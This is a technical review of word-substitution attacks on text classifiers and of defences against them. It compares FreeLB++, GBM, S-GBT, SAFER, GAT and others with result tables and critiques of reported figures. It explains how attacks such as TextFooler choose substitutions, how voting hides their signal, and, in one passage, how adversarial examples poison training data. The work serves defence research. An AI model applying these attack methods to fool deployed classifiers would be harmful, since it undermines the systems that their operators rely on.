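The guarantees for votes hold only with high probability, because the developer estimates the vote shares from a limited number of copies. DNE and ASCC offer no guarantee. Except with RanMASK, the guarantees do not cover attacks that use words from outside the synonym list. Accuracy under such attacks can be far below the guaranteed accuracy. Bouri and Saoud list 9.5% for SAFER with BERT under TextFooler.

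### Bounding derivatives: the Growth Bound Matrix and S-GBT

In July 2025, Bouri and Saoud proposed the Growth Bound Matrix (GBM), which limits how fast a network's outputs can change. Each entry Mᵢⱼ is at least as large as the derivative of output i with respect to input coordinate j, in absolute value, at every possible input. If an attacker moves the coordinates by δ, output i can change by at most

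Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ · |δⱼ|

In the small network above, the score gap changes by at most 0.5 per unit in either coordinate. Replacing "film" with "movie" moves x₁ by 4, so it can lower the gap by at most 2, from 2.5 to 0.5. Replacing "film" with "flick" can lower the gap by at most 1. This bound certifies both words with their original embeddings, which IBP could not do.

To train a model, Bouri and Saoud add the sum of all the entries of M to the loss. They derived M for CNNs, LSTMs and S4, a newer network that also reads text in sequence. But M covers only part of each network. In the two-directional LSTM (BiLSTM), it covers just the last step in each direction, and in the CNN it leaves out the final layer, which produces the class scores. Training could therefore halve the entries of M in a CNN and double the weights in the final layer, leaving the scores as sensitive as before. The sum fell in training,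 from 10,475 to 4,010 for the CNN on IMDB, but that alone doesn't show that the robust region grew.

The evidence that it grew comes from attacks. The CNN's accuracy on IMDB was 90.2% on clean reviews, 76.3% under PWWS and 84.3% under PSO, while a CNN trained with IBP had 81.7%, 75.9% and 75.9%. S4 gained less, reaching 49.4% under PWWS and 42.6% under PSO. The 84.3% is the accuracy left after the PSO attack, although the paper calls it "certified robust accuracy". For IBP, certified accuracy means the share of texts for which the bound rules out a change of label. Bouri and Saoud don't report that share, so their results can't be compared with the 74.2% that Jia and colleagues certified in 2019.

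*S-GBT*, from June 2026, adds a limit on curvature, meaning how quickly the derivatives themselves change. The smooth growth bound tensor T has an entry Tᵢⱼₖ for each output and each pair of input coordinates, at least as large as the corresponding second derivative. The paper proves that output i can change by at most

Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ · |δⱼ| + ½ · Σⱼₖ Tᵢⱼₖ · |δⱼ| · |δₖ|

This bound can't be tighter than the GBM bound for the same network, although the abstract describes it as a tighter guarantee. The left-hand sum is the whole GBM bound, and the right-hand sum is never negative. If a smooth version of the small network had the same M and a curvature bound of 0.1 along x₁, moving from "film" to "movie" would add 0.8 to the bound. The gap could then fall by 2.8, more than the 2.5 available, and the certificate would no longer hold. Any benefit from S-GBT must therefore come from training, where the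 penalty on T encourages a smoother model.

The reported gains look large. On Yahoo! Answers, a collection of questions in ten topics, the CNN's accuracy under PSO rose from 67.3% with GBM to 90.7% with S-GBT, although its clean accuracy was only 63.3%. Accuracy under attack can exceed clean accuracy here because the S-GBT paper counts only texts that the model classified correctly before the attack. Bouri and Saoud mention no such restriction for their GBM figures. Multiplying S-GBT's figures by its clean accuracy gives an estimate of its accuracy over all texts, shown in the last column (all figures in per cent):

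| Model and data | GBM: clean | GBM: under PSO | S-GBT: clean | S-GBT: under PSO, as reported | S-GBT: under PSO, all texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, IMDB | 90.2 | 84.3 | 79.4 | 92.3 | 73.3 |
| BiLSTM, IMDB | 89.6 | 84.3 | 88.4 | 92.4 | 81.7 |
| CNN, Yahoo! Answers | 72.8 | 67.3 | 63.3 | 90.7 | 57.4 |
| BiLSTM, Yahoo! Answers | 73.0 | 68.6 | 66.4 | 89.8 | 59.6 |

If the GBM figures do cover all texts, S-GBT did worse than GBM in every row, both on clean texts and under attack. Like the GBM paper, the S-GBT paper calls accuracy under PSO "certified" and does not report what share of texts its bound certifies.

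## 2021: a common benchmark and a wider search for worst cases

Li, Xu and colleagues trained BERT with ten existing defences against word substitution and attacked the resulting classifiers under the same limits to make the comparison fair. They added an eleventh method, FreeLB++, which allows much larger embedding perturbations than FreeLB. FreeLB++ gave the best protection in five of the six tests and also raised accuracy on ordinary texts.

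### The same limits for every attack

The benchmark uses AG News and IMDB, and three attacks: TextFooler, TextBugger and BERT-Attack. Li and colleagues measured clean accuracy on the whole test set and attacked 1,000 randomly chosen texts from it. Every attack had to respect four limits:

- The rewritten text must score at least 0.84 for similarity to the original, according to a model that compares sentence meanings.
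- The attack may consider at most 50 substitutes for each word.
- It may change at most 30% of the words in a news item, or 10% in a film review.
- It may query the classifier at most 50 times for each word in the text.

An average news item has 44 words, so the attacker can change up to 13 of them and make up to 2,200 queries. Li and colleagues count 208 words in an average review, which allows 20 changes and 10,400 queries. They settled on 50 substitutes per word because a longer list barely lowered BERT's accuracy further. They capped the share of changed words because many attacks have no cap and sometimes replace every word in a sentence.

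These limits are still fairly loose. Morris and colleagues had needed a sentence similarity of 0.98 to match human judgement, so some of the successful rewrites in this benchmark probably changed the meaning. The limits also favour quick, greedy attacks. In trial runs, the genetic attack and PSO did poorly within the allowed number of queries, so the results are weak evidence about an attacker with more time.

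Some defences need a list of synonyms for training. Li and colleagues built the defenders' list from ordinary word vectors and the attackers' list from TextFooler's synonym space, but the two lists still overlapped. About 70% of the words in the defenders' list also appeared in the attackers' list, and for those words the attackers' list included 73% of the defenders' synonyms.

### Results for eleven defences

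In the table, MixADA trains on blends of ordinary and adversarial examples, TA-VAT is a token-by-token version of virtual adversarial training, and InfoBERT adds penalties based on how much information the model's representations carry. PGD-K is PGD training on the embeddings with K steps. The attack columns give accuracy under attack, and all figures are percentages from Li and colleagues.

| Defence | AG News: clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack | IMDB: clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack |
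|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (BERT) | 94.5 | 19.1 | 23.5 | 27.2 | 92.1 | 10.3 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| Data augmentation | 94.4 | 38.6 | 43.3 | 42.9 | 91.9 | 19.0 | 16.1 | 7.4 |
| MixADA | 94.3 | 37.5 | 36.4 | 39.1 | 91.9 | 19.0 | 11.5 | 7.6 |
| PGD-K | 94.7 | 24.8 | 26.7 | 39.4 | 93.2 | 26.0 | 18.9 | 21.0 |
| FreeLB | 94.7 | 31.6 | 32.9 | 43.9 | 93.0 | 29.4 | 22.9 | 21.7 |
| TA-VAT | 94.8 | 31.0 | 34.2 | 45.0 | 93.0 | 28.2 | 22.8 | 19.2 |
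| InfoBERT | 95.1 | 31.8 | 36.3 | 42.4 | 92.0 | 19.2 | 12.7 | 11.3 |
| DNE | 93.9 | 28.7 | 28.2 | 42.4 | 90.4 | 28.0 | 26.5 | 27.0 |
| ASCC | 92.3 | 28.2 | 37.0 | 32.7 | 87.8 | 19.4 | 14.1 | 11.0 |
| SAFER | 94.3 | 31.8 | 41.2 | 39.3 | 91.5 | 39.5 | 40.0 | 38.5 |
| RanMASK | 91.7 | 37.9 | 45.0 | 49.5 | 92.3 | 22.0 | 18.0 | 36.0 |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1 | 51.5 | 55.9 | 41.8 | 93.2 | 45.3 | 42.9 | 39.9 |

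On AG News, FreeLB++ was well ahead of every other defence under TextFooler and TextBugger. The next best under TextFooler was data augmentation, which had the advantage of training on rewrites from a known attack. But under BERT-Attack, FreeLB++ came seventh of the eleven, behind the original FreeLB. RanMASK did best on that attack, but its clean accuracy was 3.4 points lower.

On IMDB, FreeLB++ led under all three attacks. Its 1.4-point lead over SAFER under BERT-Attack could be chance, since a figure near 40% from 1,000 texts has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

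The results for FreeLB++ have held up under the same limits. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *DiffuseDef*, trained it with five random seeds, and its accuracy under TextFooler averaged 54.7% on AG News and 44.2% on IMDB. On QNLI, a task in which the model decides whether a sentence answers a question, FreeLB++ raised accuracy under TextFooler from 21.5% to 45.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 90.8% to 90.3%.

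### Why the number of steps sets the size of the region

FreeLB++ drops FreeLB's projection back into the ball of radius ε and keeps only the steps of length α up the gradient:

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + α · g/‖g‖

where g is the gradient at step t. Dividing g by its own length makes it a vector of length 1, so each step has length exactly α. By the triangle inequality, adding a step can lengthen the perturbation by at most α:

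‖δₜ₊₁‖ ≤ ‖δₜ‖ + α

A search that starts at zero and takes t steps therefore satisfies

‖δₜ‖ ≤ tα

If the search starts from a small random perturbation, the length of that perturbation adds to the bound. With α fixed, the developer can enlarge the region only by taking more steps. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (Wang and Lin, 2025) lists the default settings in TextDefender, the code that Li, Xu and colleagues released: a step size of 0.03 and a random start of size 0.05. With these values, the search can reach 0.20 in 5 steps, 0.35 in 10 and 0.95 in 30.

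The search gets that far only if every step points the same way. If each step were at right angles to the path so far, 30 steps would end only 0.03 × √30, or about 0.16, from the starting point. The distance reached therefore depends on the shape of the loss, up to the maximum set by the number of steps.

Li, Xu and colleagues tested the effect of the ball by varying its radius on AG News:

| Radius ε | PGD-K: clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | FreeLB: clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
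|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 94.9 | 21.8 | 31.5 | 95.4 | 30.5 | 43.6 |
| 0.1 | 95.3 | 43.6 | 45.1 | 95.5 | 36.1 | 40.0 |
| 1 | 95.2 | 45.2 | 45.3 | 94.9 | 45.8 | 42.5 |
| No limit | 95.2 | 45.2 | 45.3 | 94.9 | 45.8 | 42.5 |

The last two rows are identical, which fits the bound, since a ball of radius 1 has no effect on a search that can't move that far. Without a limit, PGD-K and FreeLB give almost the same accuracy under TextFooler, so the size of the region seems to matter more than FreeLB's averaging of gradients over the steps. Under BERT-Attack, widening the region helped PGD-K but not FreeLB. FreeLB's clean accuracy fell by half a point between the smallest radius and the largest, although the paper's text describes it as rising.

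As the team increased the number of steps, clean accuracy peaked at 5 steps for both methods and then declined. Accuracy under attack peaked later, at 10 steps for PGD-K and 30 for FreeLB, and then fell too. Li, Xu and colleagues suggest that by then the perturbed examples had become too unlike real texts to be useful for training. Between 5 and 30 steps, FreeLB++ therefore gained accuracy under attack but lost clean accuracy, though the 30-step model was still more accurate than ordinary BERT on clean news items.

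It is less clear how much wider this search was than the original FreeLB's. Li, Xu and colleagues give 0.01 as a typical radius for FreeLB. Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, report using the original FreeLB paper's settings and list radii from 0.15 to 0.6. FreeLB's 31.6% in the benchmark is close to the 30.5% it reached with a radius of 0.01, so the benchmark may understate how robust FreeLB can be. In *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023), a FreeLB classifier kept 49.9% accuracy under TextFooler on AG News, nearly as much as FreeLB++, but only 28.9% on IMDB. Different attack settings could also explain the 49.9% figure.

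The experiments also don't show whether the wider region contains any actual rewrites. The perturbation covers the whole text, so a length of 0.95 spread evenly over 44 words moves each word by only 0.14. Li, Xu and colleagues did not compare these movements with the distances between synonyms. They say a larger region allows better exploration of the embedding space, which is plausible but doesn't explain why the extra protection didn't extend to BERT-Attack.

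### What a shared synonym list is worth

DNE, ASCC and SAFER all train on synonyms from a list, and their developers had usually tested them against attackers who used the same list. To measure how much sharing a list helped the defences, Li, Xu and colleagues trained each one on AG News twice, once with the attackers' list and once with a separate one.

| Defence | Clean: separate list | Clean: shared list | TextFooler: separate | TextFooler: shared | TextBugger: separate | TextBugger: shared |
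|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 94.3 | 93.8 | 31.8 | 46.6 | 41.2 | 55.4 |
| DNE | 93.9 | 93.4 | 28.7 | 44.9 | 28.2 | 42.2 |
| ASCC | 92.3 | 91.4 | 28.2 | 39.0 | 37.0 | 44.2 |

Under TextFooler, each defence lost more than half of its advantage over ordinary BERT when its list differed from the attackers' list. SAFER's advantage, for example, shrank from 27.5 points to 12.7. Even with the attackers' list, none of the three matched FreeLB++, which uses no list.

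Training on synonyms evidently makes a classifier stable mainly against the substitutions it has seen. Real attackers choose their own words, so Li, Xu and colleagues recommend that future tests use defences built without access to the attackers' synonym list.

### Votes that hide the boundary

SAFER and RanMASK label many altered copies of a text and combine the results, which the benchmark does by averaging the copies' scores. When Li, Xu and colleagues instead counted each copy's label as one vote, accuracy under TextFooler on AG News rose from 31.8% to 78.6% for SAFER, and from 21.5% to 68.6% for a version of RanMASK that hides 5% of the words. Clean accuracy stayed the same.

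Most of this gain probably comes from hiding the effect of each swap from the attack. Suppose the classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.85 on all 100 copies of a review, and a swap lowers it to 0.60 on every copy. The average score also falls to 0.60, so the attack keeps the swap and looks for another. If the copies vote, the result is 100 to 0 both before and after the swap. The attack's score doesn't change, so it stops trying to replace that word, even though two such swaps together might have changed the label.

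A version of RanMASK that hides 90% of the words gained much less from voting, rising from 37.9% to 47.9%. Its copies differ more, so they are more likely to disagree, and the attack can still use shifts in the vote as a guide. Li, Xu and colleagues therefore say that comparing voting with other defences may be unfair, and advise researchers to average the scores when testing a new method. Voting may still hinder real attackers who depend on scores, but the gain from it doesn't show that the classifier's robust region is any larger.

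Random noise can have a similar effect. AdvFooler, the method in *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations*, adds noise to a trained classifier's hidden representations while the classifier labels texts. Adding AdvFooler to the FreeLB classifier raised accuracy under the TextFooler attack from 49.9% to 63.2% on AG News and from 28.9% to 50.3% on IMDB.

DiffuseDef also adds noise to the hidden representation, then removes it with a small trained network and averages ten results. On top of FreeLB++, it reached 84.5% under TextFooler on AG News. Without adversarial training it still reached 80.3%, so most of its protection came from the steps it applies when the classifier labels a text. Li, Zhou and colleagues attribute part of the gain to randomness, which makes it harder for the attack to identify the words that matter.

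### Embedding perturbations as a defence since 2021

The 2021 results show that embedding perturbations can improve accuracy under attack as well as clean accuracy. Even with the small ball, FreeLB raised accuracy under all three attacks on both datasets. Before this benchmark, most researchers regarded these perturbations as a way to improve clean accuracy. The belief that this was the only benefit may have lasted because developers tuned their perturbations for clean accuracy, which peaked at 5 steps, while protection was greatest at 30.

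FreeLB++ offers less protection against white-box attacks, which can use the classifier's gradients. When Li, Zhou and colleagues tested it with T-PGD, a version of PGD for text, its accuracy was 19.6% on AG News and 15.5% on IMDB, compared with 8.8% and 3.0% for ordinary BERT. Under SemAttack, another white-box attack, FreeLB++'s accuracy was 58.2% on AG News but only 3.4% on IMDB. The robust region around these texts probably grew, but by much less than the TextFooler results suggest.

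Studies from 2025 found smaller gains on shorter texts. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (*Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, 2025) attacked BERT classifiers on six datasets, using the attacks' default limits instead of the benchmark's. Their method, PURE, removes the direction of greatest variation from a text's token vectors. The table gives accuracy under TextFooler, in per cent.

| Dataset | Ordinary | FreeLB | PGD | PURE |
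|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film-review sentences) | 6.3 | 10.8 | 12.6 | 30.4 |
| MR (film-review snippets) | 5.4 | 7.3 | 11.4 | 25.9 |
| CR (product reviews) | 4.0 | 11.7 | 14.6 | 37.2 |
| SUBJ (subjective or objective?) | 25.3 | 44.4 | 46.9 | 67.9 |
| MRPC (same meaning?) | 2.3 | 11.5 | 9.9 | 17.2 |
| SICK (does one sentence imply the other?) | 20.8 | 28.1 | 37.2 | 38.7 |

FreeLB improved both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack on all six datasets, but it protected only a small share of examples on datasets other than SUBJ. Plain PGD did better than FreeLB on five of the six. PURE protected far more examples than either method on most datasets, but it lowered clean accuracy on five.

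Wang and Lin tested BERT and two related models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, on four datasets. FreeLB raised accuracy under TextFooler in eight of the twelve model-dataset combinations and lowered it in three. Most of the gains were under 3 points, and the largest was 9.2 points, for BERT on MRPC. The figures behind that largest gain also appear in the PURE paper, which shares both authors, so the two studies are not fully independent.

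Wang and Lin ran five steps of 0.03 with a ball of radius 1. Those steps can reach only 0.20, so the ball never limited the search. Their "FreeLB" was in effect FreeLB++ with a sixth of the steps used on AG News, and five steps had favoured clean accuracy in the benchmark. Weak results at this setting don't show that a longer search would fail.

Their strongest method, TTSO++, reached 43.3% with BERT on SST-2, against 8.6% for FreeLB. It divides the class scores by about ten during training, which Wang and Lin say corrects the model's overconfidence. Without the same division at test time, the probabilities become more extreme and give the attack less information, so part of the gain may resemble the gain from voting.

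Bouri and Saoud report 45.3% for FreeLB++ on IMDB under TextFooler and 90.6% for their own method, GBM. But they apparently copied their figures for the older defences from the 2021 benchmark, since nearly all of them match, whereas they tested GBM on 500 reviews with TextFooler's default limits, so the gap doesn't measure the difference between the methods. One figure that doesn't match is SAFER's 9.5%, which is probably a slip for the benchmark's 39.5%. If so, SAFER holds up much better against unfamiliar synonyms than the lower figure implies.

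By June 2026, FreeLB was serving as a baseline for much larger models. Abouzaid and colleagues applied it to Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters, using three steps per batch. They combined several attacks that change characters or words. Accuracy is in per cent:

| Dataset | Clean: no defence | Clean: FreeLB | Attacked: no defence | Attacked: FreeLB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (fact checking) | 51.8 | 76.3 | 24.5 | 67.3 |
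| SIQA (social situations) | 52.6 | 82.1 | 40.6 | 65.0 |
| HotpotQA (multi-step questions) | 44.0 | 46.8 | 51.0 | 43.8 |
| CSQA (common sense) | 68.1 | 74.1 | 48.0 | 22.1 |

FreeLB improved clean accuracy on all four tasks, but under attack it helped on two and hurt on the other two. Abouzaid and colleagues blame the mismatch between FreeLB's small changes to the embeddings and attacks that replace whole tokens. Some of the numbers are doubtful. The undefended model did better on HotpotQA under attack than on clean inputs, and on FEVER the shares of attacked inputs that the FreeLB model got right and wrong add up to 110%.

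The same paper's combined defence refused to answer 81% of attacked FEVER inputs and was 89.4% accurate on the rest. FreeLB answered every input, so the two accuracy figures are not directly comparable.

Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026), in *Small Data, Big Noise*, still describe the embedding-perturbation methods FreeLB and SMART as aimed mainly at generalisation. They adapt embedding perturbation to methods that fine-tune only a small fraction of a model's parameters, to help models cope with typing errors and scarce training data.

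The extra computation also limits how often developers use adversarial training. In Wang and Lin's tests, FreeLB with five steps made training take 2.2 to 3.1 times as long. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes an entry in a logical reasoning competition. Its developers tried FreeLB on a smaller model and got a ranking score of 57.53. A penalty for inconsistent predictions gave the same score and needed less computation, so they dropped FreeLB when they moved to a larger model.

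## 2022: training examples near and beyond the boundary, and their cost in accuracy and time

FreeLB++ lost clean accuracy when its search ran for too many steps. In *Improving Robustness of Language Models from a Geometry-aware Perspective*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2022) proposed that this happens because a long search can carry a perturbed text far past the decision boundary. Training on that text under its original label would then interfere with learning from ordinary texts. They therefore looked for training examples that come close to the boundary without crossing it.

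### Training only on sentences that fooled a classifier

The team first attacked the training sentences of SST-2, which are positive or negative sentences from film reviews, by substituting words until a classifier changed its label. They then trained a BERT model only on the altered sentences, with their original labels. It learned to label almost all of them correctly, but was right on only about 15% of ordinary test sentences. Next, they restored the last word the attack had changed in each altered sentence, which returned the sentence to the correct side of the boundary. A model trained only on these restored sentences scored about 93%, the same as one trained on the original data.

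Guessing between two classes would score about 50%, so a model that scores 15% has learned a useful rule and reversed it: the opposite answers would be right 85% of the time. The way the attack selects sentences can explain this. The attacked classifier mislabels every successful rewrite, so a model can fit all of those rewrites perfectly by answering the opposite of that classifier. Ordinary BERT is 92.4% accurate on clean sentences, so this rule would score 7.6% on them. Once the last word is restored, the attacked classifier labels every sentence correctly, so a model can fit the sentences perfectly by giving the same answers as the classifier, which would score 92.4% on clean sentences. The measured results, 15% and 93%, are close to these figures.

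Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, found the same reversal in image classifiers. They used PGD to alter every CIFAR-10 training image to fool one fixed network, kept the original labels, and trained a new network on the result. It classified 99.99% of the altered images correctly but only 6.25% of clean test images, less than the 10% expected from guessing. Random noise of the same maximum size left accuracy at 90.5%, so distortion alone wasn't the cause.

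When the attack pushed all the dog images towards "cat", the new network labelled ordinary cats as dogs because it had learned to treat non-robust cat patterns as signs of a dog. Relabelling each altered image with the wrong class the attack had produced raised accuracy from 6.25% to 75.7%. In text, an attack on a positive review presumably adds words that BERT associates with negative reviews, and a model trained on the rewrite learns to associate them with positive ones. The image result makes this explanation plausible but doesn't prove it for SST-2.

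The 15% therefore doesn't show that sentences beyond the boundary lower accuracy in every training set. When Zhu, Gu and colleagues mixed such sentences with the original data, clean accuracy fell from 92.4% to 92.2% on SST-2 and rose from 91.2% to 91.4% on IMDB. A model that also trains on the original sentences can't rely on the reversed rule, because that rule gets most of them wrong. Fowl and colleagues saw a similar effect on CIFAR-10, where a network scored 87.9% when trained on a clean fifth of the images and 88.2% when altered versions of the rest were added.

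Making new examples as the model changes also prevents the reversal, because the new examples contradict whatever rule the model has just learned. In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2019), an image network trained only on continually updated adversarial examples scored 78.2% on clean images, compared with 81.7% after ordinary training. This drop is far smaller than a reversal would produce. Training a larger network first on adversarial images and then on clean ones raised its clean accuracy by 0.3 points, to 84.8%.

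### GAT: stopping one word short

The idea of stopping near the boundary came from work on images. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, observed that a fixed number of PGD steps can move images of one class in among those of another. They stopped the search when the model's predicted label changed, or a few steps later, and called the results "friendly adversarial data". On CIFAR-10 this raised clean accuracy from 87.3% with Mądry and colleagues' method to 89.3%, and accuracy under PGD was almost unchanged (45.8% and 46.1%). Searching further past the boundary lowered clean accuracy, while robustness soon levelled off.

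Zhu, Gu and colleagues borrowed the word "friendly" for examples that stop just before the boundary instead of just past it. The following example of their method, geometry-aware adversarial training (GAT), uses invented substitutes and probabilities.

1. Fine-tune BERT in the ordinary way. Suppose it gives "This film offers many delights and surprises" a probability of 0.85 for positive.
2. Attack the sentence one word at a time. Changing "delights" to "joys" lowers the probability to 0.68, changing "surprises" to "shocks" lowers it to 0.55, and changing "offers" to "provides" lowers it to 0.41, which flips the label.
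3. Put back the last word. "This film offers many joys and shocks" has a probability of 0.55 and is still positive. This is the friendly example.
4. Do the same for every training text, once, and store the results under the original labels.
5. During training, search for a harmful embedding perturbation of both the original text X and the friendly text X_f. The search can be a single gradient step, as in Miyato and colleagues' method, or several steps of FreeLB++.
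6. Update the model to lower the sum of three losses:

L(f(X), y) + L(f(X + δ), y) + L(f(X_f + δ_f), y)

The word changes cover most of the distance to the boundary, so the gradient search has less distance left to cover. In the example, the score gap shrinks from 1.7 to 0.2. If the gap can change by at most 10 per unit of movement in the embeddings, flipping the prediction takes a perturbation of at least 0.17 from the original sentence, but possibly only 0.02 from the friendly example. With steps of 0.03, the search needs at least six steps from the original and possibly only one from the friendly example.

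But undoing one change doesn't always leave a sentence near the boundary. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (2023) describes how a word-by-word attack lowers the probability of the true label with each change until the label flips. The drops can be any size. If the last change lowered the probability from 0.80 to 0.35, undoing it would leave the sentence far from the boundary. If the attack needed only one change, the friendly example would be the original sentence. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), 26% of the successful TextFooler rewrites of Yelp training reviews differed from the original by only one or two words, as did 11% of those for AG News. Some of the 93% score may therefore reflect training on nearly ordinary sentences.

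### What the friendly examples added

Zhu, Gu and colleagues attacked BERT classifiers under limits like those of the 2021 benchmark. The attacker could change up to 10% of the words in an IMDB review and up to 15% in an SST-2 sentence, which is two words in an average sentence of 17. The attack columns give accuracy under attack, in per cent.

| Training | SST-2: clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | BAE | IMDB: clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | BAE |
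|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.4 | 32.8 | 38.5 | 39.8 | 91.2 | 30.7 | 38.9 | 36.0 |
| Successful rewrites added | 92.2 | 46.7 | 42.0 | 41.2 | 91.4 | 34.6 | 40.5 | 37.0 |
| FreeLB++, 30 steps | 93.4 | 45.6 | 47.4 | 42.9 | 92.3 | 49.8 | 56.0 | 48.3 |
| FreeLB++, 50 steps | 92.0 | 45.5 | 47.4 | 44.6 | 92.3 | 50.2 | 56.5 | 48.2 |
| GAT, 1 step | 92.8 | 45.8 | 49.0 | 45.5 | 91.8 | 58.3 | 60.4 | 54.6 |
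| GAT, 10 steps | 93.2 | 49.5 | 52.4 | 48.3 | 92.0 | 50.7 | 54.7 | 50.7 |
| GAT, 30 steps | 92.7 | 52.5 | 53.8 | 46.1 | 92.4 | 59.0 | 62.2 | 54.4 |

With 30 steps, GAT raised accuracy under TextFooler by about 20 points on SST-2 and 28 on IMDB, and clean accuracy rose slightly. The SST-2 figures come from 872 sentences, so each figure under attack has a standard error of about 1.7 points, and many of the smaller differences could be due to chance. On IMDB, GAT with one step did better than GAT with ten under all three attacks, which the geometric explanation doesn't predict.

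On SST-2, GAT also raised the accuracy of two stronger models under TextFooler, from 38.8% to 52.1% for RoBERTa and from 53.7% to 60.4% for DeBERTa, with clean accuracy almost unchanged. Under the PSO attack, GAT raised BERT's accuracy from 23.9% to 39.7%, but FreeLB++ with 50 steps had already reached 38.4%, so the friendly examples may have added nothing against that attack.

An ablation (a test that removes parts of a method to see what each contributes) separates the friendly examples from the gradient search. These are results on SST-2 under TextBugger, in per cent:

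| Sentences added to the originals | No search: clean | Attacked | 1 step: clean | Attacked | FreeLB++, 30 steps: clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.4 | 38.5 | 92.5 | 39.6 | 93.4 | 47.4 |
| Rewrites past the boundary | 92.2 | 42.0 | 91.3 | 42.7 | 90.9 | 51.5 |
| Friendly examples | 92.7 | 44.4 | 92.8 | 49.0 | 92.7 | 53.8 |

Without a gradient search, the two kinds of added sentence differ by half a point in clean accuracy, which is within the noise. With 30 steps, the gap grows to 1.8 points when the search starts from sentences that have already crossed the boundary and pushes them further. The wider gap is better evidence for the geometric explanation than the 15% score, because every model in the ablation also trained on the original sentences. Friendly examples with a single step gave about as much protection as 30 steps of FreeLB++ without friendly examples.

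Fewer search steps may not save much computing. Zhu, Gu and colleagues count the steps but give no training times, and the attack that makes the friendly examples also takes time. Against ordinary BERT, TextFooler made an average of 714 queries per IMDB review. A 30-step search in each of ten passes through the data requires 300 forward and backward passes through the model per review. These take about as long as 900 queries, since a backward pass takes roughly twice as long as a forward one. If the attack on the training reviews was as slow as TextFooler, it would have used up most of the saving. For SST-2, at 73 queries per sentence, the saving would be large. Developers can also reuse the stored examples in later training runs.

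The paper acknowledges that stored friendly examples become outdated because the decision boundary keeps moving during training. A sentence that starts with a probability of 0.55 may soon reach 0.95, which puts it far from the current boundary. Generating new examples for every batch would keep them close to the boundary, but the team decided this would take too much computation. Renewing examples can also lower accuracy. *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) generated new adversarial sentences in every pass through the data. The attack's success rate fell over time, but so did clean accuracy on IMDB. Those sentences had crossed the boundary, so the result doesn't show whether renewing friendly examples would also lower accuracy.

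### Accuracy and training time measured side by side

Also in 2022, Altinisik and colleagues compared seven ways of training BERT and timed each one. They trained one set of models on IMDB and another on MR, a collection of film-review snippets. They also tested both sets on Yelp business reviews to see how well the models performed on unfamiliar material.

Two of the methods add ordinary variations of the training texts before training starts. Back-translation translates each text into another language and back, and SSMBA hides some words and has a language model fill them in. Three others rewrite texts to fool the model as it trains: A2T, a variant of A2T that takes its substitutes from BERT, and BERT-Attack. The last two, PGD training and LDS, perturb the embeddings with three gradient steps. LDS penalises changes in the model's prediction, as virtual adversarial training does. The table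 covers the models trained on IMDB. The attack columns give success rates, so lower is better, and all figures except the times are percentages.

| Training | Minutes | Clean: IMDB | Clean: Yelp | TextFooler | A2T attack | BAE | PSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79 | 93.5 | 91.2 | 80.6 | 59.5 | 68.8 | 46.4 |
| SSMBA | 113 | 93.5 | 91.2 | 81.3 | 59.2 | 61.5 | 41.8 |
| Back-translation | 211 | 93.4 | 91.5 | 45.9 | 36.4 | 41.4 | 42.8 |
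| A2T | 1,600 | 92.6 | 90.0 | 86.5 | 51.1 | 65.0 | 35.3 |
| A2T with BERT's substitutes | 1,494 | 92.7 | 89.2 | 65.3 | 43.7 | 52.5 | 35.4 |
| BERT-Attack | 1,495 | 92.6 | 90.0 | 72.8 | 49.4 | 57.9 | 30.2 |
| LDS | 163 | 93.2 | 92.1 | 91.5 | 56.9 | 66.5 | 70.8 |
| PGD | 158 | 93.8 | 92.1 | 94.7 | 43.0 | 61.0 | 66.2 |

PGD doubled the training time, and A2T multiplied it by 20. Almost all of A2T's extra time went into searching for rewrites, which Altinisik and colleagues say takes six seconds per example. With Yoo and Qi's settings, A2T rewrites a fifth of the 25,000 training reviews in each of three passes, so finding all 15,000 rewrites takes 1,500 minutes.

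Rewriting also lowered accuracy, especially on texts from outside the training domain. For classifiers trained on IMDB, the three rewriting methods lowered accuracy by less than a point on IMDB and by 1.2 to 2.1 points on Yelp. For those trained on the short MR snippets, the loss was 0.7 to 1.7 points on MR and 3.4 to 6.7 on Yelp. A developer who tested only on the training domain would have missed most of this loss. Like Yoo and Qi, Altinisik and colleagues suspect that some rewrites no longer fit their original labels.

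PGD raised clean accuracy in all four tests, by 0.3 to 1.3 points. LDS gained 1.2 points on MR, but the same model lost 5.3 on Yelp.

The team tested whether PGD's gains reflect a better grasp of language or only memorised examples. They trained BERT to label parts of speech and examined which words most strongly activated particular neurons. For the neurons linked to adjectives, 2 of the 15 most activating words were adjectives after ordinary training, compared with 6 of 10 after PGD. But for those linked to past-tense verbs, the matching words fell from 5 of 5 to none. A simple model that used only the top ten neurons scored 35.3% with PGD and 34.2% without. These numbers are too small and too mixed to explain the gain in accuracy.

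On IMDB, back-translation gave the best protection overall, although it isn't designed to fool the model. Attacks succeeded 41.6% of the time on average against back-translation, compared with 49.2% against the next best method. Altinisik and colleagues think long reviews make it easier to produce good and varied translations. On the shorter MR snippets, the average was 56.5% for back-translation, almost the same as the 56.1% for A2T and BERT-Attack. Back-translation changes many words at once and uses their context, so it may cover more of a long review's permitted versions than a few targeted substitutions do.

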